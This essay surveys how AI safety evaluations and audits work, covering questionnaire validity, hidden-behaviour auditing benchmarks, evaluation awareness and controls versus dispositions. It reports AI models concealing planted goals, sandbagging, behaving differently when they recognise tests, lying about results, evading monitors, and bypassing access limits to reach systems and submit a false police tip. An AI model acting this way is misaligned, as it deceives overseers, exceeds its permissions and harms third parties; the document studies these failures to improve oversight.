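Developers act as though they can learn a good deal about a model's disposition. If nobody could, assessors would lose little by checking only logs and stop buttons. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The company uses such tests to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. How informative that score is depends on the tests, and the most common kind is probably also among the cheapest.

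### Asking the model what it would do

A tester can describe a situation and ask the model how it would act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls such tests questionnaire-style assessments. In one question from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

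Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify two assumptions that a tester needs in order to get from such answers to a verdict on safety:

- **Scaffold-generalization:** the model's answers match what it does as an agent. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information, gives it tools and carries out its commands.
- **Situation-generalization:** the model's behaviour carries over to the whole range of situations it will meet in use.

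The online shop could ask its refund agent whether it would tell a customer that the return period had ended when a week remained. Almost any current model would answer no. At work, the same model reads a long complaint, an order record, a returns policy and an instruction to close cases quickly, and nobody points out that its honesty is at stake. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference between these situations with a model that learns it will be replaced. The questionnaire version states the facts in one paragraph and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. In the realistic version, the news is in one email among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy.

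Their evidence against scaffold-generalization varies in strength. Models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives two different predictions of its behaviour in the same situation, at least one is wrong. They also cite experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when given tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

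Other evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite concerns ability rather than disposition. One model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, while a similar model without them answered 3.9%. Even the chat experiments compare two responses to a request and don't check a model's prediction against its later behavior. They call their evidence preliminary and treat the question as open.

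Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's charge of poor construct validity does not depend on settling that question. Psychologists who write a questionnaire about extraversion have to show that high scorers behave in an extraverted way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young want the same evidence from anyone who presents a questionnaire as a test of a model's safety. They accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in a chatbot that only talks, and would welcome one validated this way for agents.

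Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave a talk on the same argument, titled *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*. The bias can therefore arise among people who already study dispositions. Questionnaires are plausibly popular because they are easy to set up, need little computing power and produce answers that are easy to grade, though nobody seems to have asked the people who build them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest validating a test by trying it on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have trained to have a known bad tendency. If a test misses the tendency in these models, there is no reason to trust it to detect that tendency in others. Researchers can check auditors the same way.

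### Looking for a planted objective

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues published the results of an exercise they called an auditing game. They trained a model to game the rewards it received in training and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

The game showed that skilled people can sometimes uncover a disposition that a model has learned to hide. With only four teams and one model, it gives little idea of how often. Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. In a later game, Taylor and colleagues had auditors look for models that were sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming on tests. The auditors could not identify these models from their inputs and outputs alone.

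Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because good auditors are scarce and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents audit the model that Marks and colleagues had trained.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench applies this approach to many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They trained two versions on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every version not to disclose the behaviour, using a milder method for one version in each pair and a more effective method for the other.

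The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target until it had written about 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a further AI model judged that any one of the ten was right. The auditor made 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
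| Conversation, plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the target's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that gives the target raw text to continue | 58.0% |

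The gains in the last three rows depended on the helper model. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for those techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it often failed to use the techniques.

One of the planted behaviours resembles the refund agent that misleads only a narrow group of customers. The target gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would see nothing wrong. But when the helper got the target to write the user's side of a conversation, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Auditors can therefore sometimes find a narrow trigger without guessing it.

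Tools that read a model's internals helped in some cases. Some targets had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents and had received the milder training against confession. With these targets, conversation alone succeeded in one of 16 attempts. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, raised this to eight. Two of the helper-based methods reached 15. Across the benchmark, tools that needed access to internals did worse than the best tools that didn't need it.

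Across all tools, the auditor's success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of targets to 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and received the more effective training against confession, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation there by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group, if any, resembles a future model with a dangerous disposition. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a tendency that emerges more diffusely. But a stronger auditor with more time might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

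### False alarms

Besides the success rate, a regulator needs to know how often the auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. AuditBench cannot show this, because every target has a planted behaviour. The scoring also does not penalise wrong guesses, since one correct guess in ten counts as a success. Models under honesty steering often claimed misalignment they did not have, which distracted the auditor from the real behaviour.

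Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 models, 50 of which have a dangerous hidden behaviour, and the audit catches 58% of those but also wrongly flags 20% of the clean models. It would flag 29 dangerous models and 190 clean ones, so only 13% of the flagged models would be dangerous. It would clear 781 models, 21 of them dangerous, so a model that passed would have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% before the audit. Passing would be useful evidence, but certifying that the model had no hidden objective would greatly overstate it.

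An auditor could reduce the false alarms by following up each accusation. If an audit flags a model as favouring Russia, for example, a second team can test that claim. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of the right one, so cheap automated audits may be most useful for showing human auditors where to look.

### Whether a model has changed

An auditor returning to the online shop may only want to know whether its refund agent has become less honest since the last visit. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) treats this as a measurement problem, like checking a laboratory scale before trusting it.

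Suppose a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after an update. If the tester collected 1,000 answers from each version, that is an increase from four misaligned answers to nine. Two samples of the same size from an unchanged model with a rate in between would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Kaplan then deliberately changes a model by different amounts, called "known doses", to see how small a change the test can detect. When the test finds nothing, Kaplan states how large a change it could have missed.

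Kaplan tried the method on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. The doses were training sets of medical advice, with the harmful share ranging from none to all. The test questions covered whether a model sought more resources or access than its task required, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests. The null tests found no difference, and the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

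Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. These changes were concentrated in a few dispositions, so a single score averaged over all the questions would not have shown them.

Qwen can reason step by step before it answers. Even after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful, it answered like a model trained only on correct advice. Its answers changed noticeably only when the harmful share reached 90%, although readings of its internal activations had shifted steadily as the share rose. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the answers shifted steadily too.

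The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model does not seem to have been secretly planning harm. Reasoning apparently counteracted an inclination that the training had changed. Whether the model's disposition looks good or bad therefore depends on how much it reasons, a setting that operators often adjust to save time and money. The shop's agent could pass an audit in March and start misleading customers in April because someone had shortened its reasoning. An auditor without access to the model's internals could still have found the problem by testing the agent with both longer and shorter reasoning.

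Kaplan's method is better developed than the evidence that it works on large commercial models. The two models were small, and the harmful training was deliberate. The chat questions also looked like tests, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection applies. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself cancels out any constant bias in the AI judge that scores the answers, but not a model's tendency to treat test questions differently from real ones. Kaplan looked for signs of this tendency and found none, but could not rule it out.

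### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness became a practical problem for auditors during 2025. In a November talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research put the rate of awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn also said that models looked for their grading scripts and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

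Models' awareness of being tested also complicates a study from that year, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason about explicit safety rules before acting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that this training substantially reduced covert behaviour. But according to Hobbhahn, covert behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it.

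A hypothetical example shows how this can distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 8.2%. If training only raises that share to 80%, the measured rate falls to 2.8%, although the model behaves exactly as before in real use. A real improvement could produce the same drop, so researchers need to measure test awareness to tell the two causes apart.

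Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, which can give different results. The first systematic study, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, asked models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) extends this approach to newer models and makes it easier to check whether the results hold for other prompts and kinds of test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to separate test prompts from real ones. In all six models it examines, the classifier, given one prompt of each kind, would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

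A model can distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness but did not always voice it. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. An auditor who only searches transcripts for phrases like "this looks like a test" will undercount evaluation awareness.

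### The measurements of late 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a more detailed figure, and the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how the company produced it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge then scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

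In cheema's view, the card gives little information about how awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% might include cases where the model became more careful because it suspected a test, and others where it took the situation less seriously. A reader therefore would not know whether to adjust Anthropic's other results up or down to correct for this.

In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect directly by giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

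peralice describes the results, which came from a couple of days' work, as very tentative. The 34% and 7% come from a single task, chosen because it had been especially revealing in earlier work. Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models on a set of tasks built to tempt models into cheating, but it did cheat on a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark, so its low rate on the first set may partly reflect skill at recognizing that kind of test. For a few of the attempts marked as cheating, peralice at first suspected a faulty grader, then found that the model had lied about numbers in its own code.

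Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models whose outputs most often misidentified the test's purpose.

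When Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were being evaluated, performance did not change significantly. It improved substantially when the models were told the test's correct objective, and worsened substantially when they were told an incorrect one. This may explain part of the apparent conflict with peralice's result, because the line peralice added both revealed a test and stated that it measured the agent's behaviour, which was a strong hint about what to do. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

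Given these results, an auditor needs some way to compare how each model behaves in tests and in real use. The auditor cannot assume that a model behaves worse in use than in a test, or subtract a fixed amount for evaluation awareness.

### Testing on real conversations

In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers remove identifying details from conversations that users had with an earlier model, then give those conversations to a new model before its release. Because the conversations are real, the new model should have fewer clues that it is being tested. They also cover situations that a tester might not think of. The shop could do the same with its refund agent by giving last month's complaints to an updated version and seeing how it answers them.

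Outside auditors seldom have such records, so OpenAI examined whether public conversations could replace private ones. Its researchers sampled roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five recent models write a new final reply to each. An AI judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with their best estimates for real use. They note that people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not reveal the same failures.

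Replaying a conversation also works less well for agents. Once the new agent acts differently from the old one, the recorded replies and results may no longer fit. To continue, the tester has to simulate how the customer or computer system would have reacted, which gives the agent new chances to detect that something is artificial.

*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that auditors need data from real use to confirm that a measure of evaluation awareness is accurate, whether the measure relies on activations or on the model's written reasoning. No such data exists for a new model before release, so auditors can only assume that a measure that worked for earlier models will work for the new one. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in peralice's experiment suggests that this assumption can fail from one release to the next.

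### What an auditor could sign

Auditors foresaw much of this. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), Apollo Research listed limits of the work it was about to begin, including false confidence, developers' overfitting to audits and the lack of guarantees from behavioural tests. It also argued that an audit can be worthwhile without finding every flaw, since finding some already reduces risk.

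Withholding results is sometimes the responsible choice. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for crimes. The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to represent what it would do in a real situation. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue any alignment assessment, for a similar reason.

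When the evidence is better, an auditor can sign a statement about the conditions they tested. For the refund agent, it might read:

> We randomly selected 600 of the shop's customer conversations from February and had the March version of the agent answer them, with the shop's own instructions, tools and reasoning setting. We read every reply and found none that were misleading. In a separate trial, we caught 80 of 100 misleading replies that a colleague had planted. We had no access to the model's internals and did not measure whether the agent recognised the test. This statement no longer applies if the shop changes the model, its instructions or its reasoning setting.

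The auditors found no misleading replies in 600 conversations, so they can be 95% confident that they would flag fewer than about 0.5% of replies to similar customers. Since they catch only about 80% of misleading replies, the true rate could be slightly above 0.6%. If the shop has 20,000 such conversations a month, as many as 125 customers could be misled each month. The sample might also have missed a small group entirely, since a group making up one in a thousand customers had only a 45% chance of appearing in it. The calculation also assumes that the agent responded to the replayed conversations as it would to real ones, so the statement has to mention test recognition even though the auditors did not measure it.

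A failure rate is less useful for a disposition that might cause a catastrophe the first time it appeared. An auditor would then have to judge an argument that combines several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades its claims by likelihood and rates severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice as "very unlikely". The supporting claims rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the company trained these models, and tests of their alignment. The report rates some of these claims only "somewhat unlikely", and it lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

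An outside auditor with enough access could check whether the evidence supports each of those grades, and could disagree with one without rejecting the rest. The grades also have to change with the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. An auditor who had signed the earlier rating would have had to withdraw it, even though nobody had retrained the models.

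## The argument for relying on controls

An auditor's statement about a model's disposition may no longer hold once somebody shortens the model's reasoning. A payment limit in a shop's software still applies after that change, and would still apply if the shop switched to another model. Some people conclude that companies should rely mainly on such limits and assume as little as possible about what a model is inclined to do.

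### Treating a model as an insider

Microsoft's chief executive made this case in October 2026 in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He points out that engineers can trace ordinary software's behavior to particular code, but cannot trace a model's output to particular training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions, and the companies remain responsible for the results whatever the model's provider has promised.

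"Setting aside the hard problem of alignment", Nadella proposes that companies treat a model as they would a powerful insider. Even a well-meaning insider can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, so companies already give each employee an identity, limit what the employee can reach, log activity and contain any damage. Nadella wants the controls on a model to sit outside it. This follows a principle of information security from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

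An instruction telling the refund agent never to pay more than €200 fails that test because it works only if the agent obeys, whereas code in the payment system that rejects larger payments passes. Nadella also wants tamper-proof records that humans can read, continuous testing that includes attacks and failures, and an authorised person who can stop a model mid-task. Models may check each other, but a company that relies on this alone can end up with one opaque model checking another.

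The argument is strongest for companies that buy their models. The online shop cannot retrain its agent or inspect how the developer trained it, but it can decide what the agent can access. Microsoft sells security and identity software, so it would profit if customers took this advice, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

The comparison with employees also supports studying dispositions. A bank limits what its cashiers can withdraw, but it also checks their references and watches new staff more closely than old ones. Every copy of a model also has exactly the same weaknesses, which is seldom true of two cashiers. Nadella's answer to this shared weakness is never to depend on a single model for an important outcome. This helps only if the models fail in different ways, and finding out whether they do requires studying how they behave.

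### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

A month earlier, Microsoft had published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which is largely about how models should behave. The 37-page draft, released on 14 September, is meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026).

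Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Both requirements concern a model's dispositions, and a working stop button does not show whether a model would accept being stopped or would hurry to finish its task first. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody can say how well its models would follow it.

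Suleyman (2026) also argues, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, that what a model believes about itself could decide whether anyone can control it. He objects to the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, which treats the model's moral status as uncertain. He thinks a model trained this way would act as though it were entitled to freedoms and rights, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". The prediction is speculative, but anyone who accepts it has to care about dispositions, because it implies that containment could fail for one model and work for another of equal ability.

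Microsoft's position is therefore less one-sided than Nadella's post suggests. The company wants both a model that won't misbehave and controls that would hold if it did.

### Duties that a court can enforce

A law is of little use if nobody can prove that a company broke it. Suppose a regulator requires a shop's AI agent to get human approval for every refund above €200. A bank record of a €201 refund with no approval attached would prove a breach. Suppose the rule were instead that the agent must not be inclined to mislead customers. The regulator finds 12 misleading replies in 400 conversations, and the shop calls them honest errors. A court would have to decide how many errors amount to an inclination, and the shop could not have known the answer beforehand. Companies can reasonably ask for rules that let them tell whether they are complying.

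However, a court can punish the harm a disposition causes without establishing the disposition. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable because its website's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The passenger only had to show what the chatbot had said and what the airline's policy actually was. A law can also require a company to run a specified test and report the result, as the EU's code for general-purpose models does. Proving that a company didn't run the test is as easy as proving that it didn't keep a log.

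The need for proof is therefore a good reason to write precise duties, but those duties can cover tests and outcomes as well as controls. Liability for outcomes has weaknesses, because a customer who is wrongly told that the return period has ended may never discover the error, and compensation after a catastrophe comes too late. Duties about documents can also be hard to enforce, as New York's audit law showed.

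### Limits that work for many dispositions

A control is most valuable when nobody knows what the model is like. Suppose the refund agent handles 20,000 conversations a month, and the shop has no idea how often it would try to pay more than it should. The rate might be one conversation in 100,000 or one in 100. Suppose also that the payment limit fails once in every 1,000 attempts:

| How often the agent tries to overpay | Attempts per month | Overpayments per month with the limit |
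|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 conversations | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 conversations | 200 | 0.2 |

Even in the bad case, the shop would suffer about one overpayment every five months. It gets this protection without knowing which row applies. If it knew that the first row applied, the limit would hardly be worth installing. No test of the agent's honesty offers comparable protection, since the shop can only use the result to judge how worried to be.

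The calculation assumes that the limit fails at the same low rate for every agent. That is reasonable for an agent that makes occasional mistakes, but not for one that looks for ways around the limit. Such an agent could split a €600 refund into three payments of €200, and the limit would then fail every time. In the second row, overpayments would rise from 0.2 a month to 200. The shop can close this gap by capping the total for each customer, but only if someone foresees the split payments before the agent tries them.

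The agent can also cause harm through actions that a control permits. If it approved every claim at the €200 maximum, it could pay out €4 million a month without breaking the limit. Tighter limits would help with that, but they would not stop the agent from lying about the return period. The shop cannot forbid it to tell customers about return periods, because that is its job.

### What a control assumes about the model

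Events at the leading laboratories in 2026 show the extent of these problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In an incident at OpenAI, the barrier was in place, but models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability.

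A sealed test environment protects the outside world only if the model cannot find a flaw that the environment's builders missed, or would not use one if it did. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions using internet access that the evaluators had deliberately given it, so a more secure environment would not have prevented them.

Monitoring also depends on the model, because many monitors read a model's written reasoning, which is useful only while it reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic tries not to train models on their written reasoning, since this can teach a model to hide what it is thinking, but it found that it had accidentally trained some models this way. When Anthropic later added a monitor to its training environments, its engineers had to consider the disposition the monitor might create, and they adapted it so that training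 would not reward the model for evading it.

A control can also be in place without covering everything it should. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents had gaps. At Anthropic, a company-wide security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the July incidents occurred. Anthropic's human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

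Controls can still be useful despite these failures. Better isolation would have prevented some of the incidents, and a company can usually close a gap it finds in its monitoring. But the failures weaken the claim that a company can ignore what its model is inclined to do. As models become more capable, the strength of a control depends more on whether the model would try to defeat it.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

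Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger lies in the attachment, which the model that wrote the message had no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters and web browsers.

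Their position doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience includes defences outside any developer's control, so an auditor who examined only one model's stop button and logs would miss much of it.

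The argument for relying on controls is persuasive about misuse, where the harmful intention belongs to the user, but weaker when the harm originates with the model. One way to test it is to change the model and keep its surroundings the same. Anthropic did roughly this in an experiment on reward hacking. Its researchers trained a model in 80 real training environments where cheating was possible, then tested it in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. They also tested the same model as it was before this training and several publicly available Claude models.

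The model that had learned to cheat broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. In other tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. None of the other models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity scenarios, so the difference came from the models.

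Another AI model simulated the results of every action in the experiment, so the models being tested might have realised that nothing was real. The researchers had also deliberately selected flawed training environments. Despite these limits, the experiment shows that a model's training can affect safety when the context stays fixed. Context can matter just as much, since the same model would have done no damage in a properly sealed environment. A regulator who accepts that safety depends on more than the model still has a reason to ask about the model.

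### Claude on real websites

Both sides can find support in Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. It sorts the behaviour into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

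In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic first responded by cutting off live web access in all its internal evaluations.

Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders to submit an invented tip. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

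Someone who favours controls could argue that knowing about this sort of disposition did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic had already described in its system cards models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Cutting off web access took effect at once and covered every model in those evaluations, including Haiku 4.5, which dates from 2025, while better training would mostly benefit future models. And if somebody had checked outgoing forms before Claude could send them, the police would never have received the tip, whatever Claude's reason for writing it.

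Someone who favours studying dispositions could answer that the token, the fee and the limits on the fetching tool were controls too, and Claude got round them. Microsoft's draft code would require a model to fail the task in that situation. The suspension protects websites from Anthropic's tests but doesn't change Claude's tendency to continue, which matters well beyond those tests because customers give their agents web access for ordinary work.

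The suspension may even make the tendency harder to study. Without the live web, testers have to imitate it, and an imitation gives the model more reason to suspect a test. In the July incidents, Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access when it did, and the company thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. It now recommends telling models that they should not use the internet, rather than that they cannot. That wording is accurate, but it works only if the model is inclined to obey.

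Work on Claude's disposition was already under way before the October report, alongside work on controls:

| 2026 | What Anthropic did | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded three days of a model's training after signs of reward hacking | Disposition |
| April | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty | Disposition |
| April to early summer | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Controls |
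| August | Reported a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment | Controls |
| August | Published the experiment on models that learn to cheat | Disposition |
| September | Published a study of why Claude acted as it did in the earlier incidents | Disposition |
| October | Suspended live web access in internal evaluations | Controls |

For the September study, researchers edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue. Anthropic reported that the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This is evidence against the explanation that the model had simply mistaken a real situation for an exercise. Anthropic also found that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions and had sometimes tried to stop. The company thought offensive actions were unlikely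 in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases make that less reassuring, because getting round a fee or a page-fetching limit is closer to ordinary web research.

The table gives a rare example of a company moving staff towards controls. Anthropic acknowledges that the spring security effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Besides the product engineers, some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Controls therefore displaced some other work, but the company does not report moving anyone away from studying Claude's behaviour, and it overhauled its training environments during the same months. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, which does not give the number of people who worked on dispositions before or after.

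The earlier work cannot count as a response to the October cases. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, mentions a new blocker, which is another control. But the October report is a study of behaviour, and Anthropic presents it as part of an effort to publish such findings more often. To show that it had also changed the disposition, the company could give later models the same blocked pages and access tokens and report how often they stop. For this test, it would need a convincing copy of the web or would have to restore the access it has just cut off.
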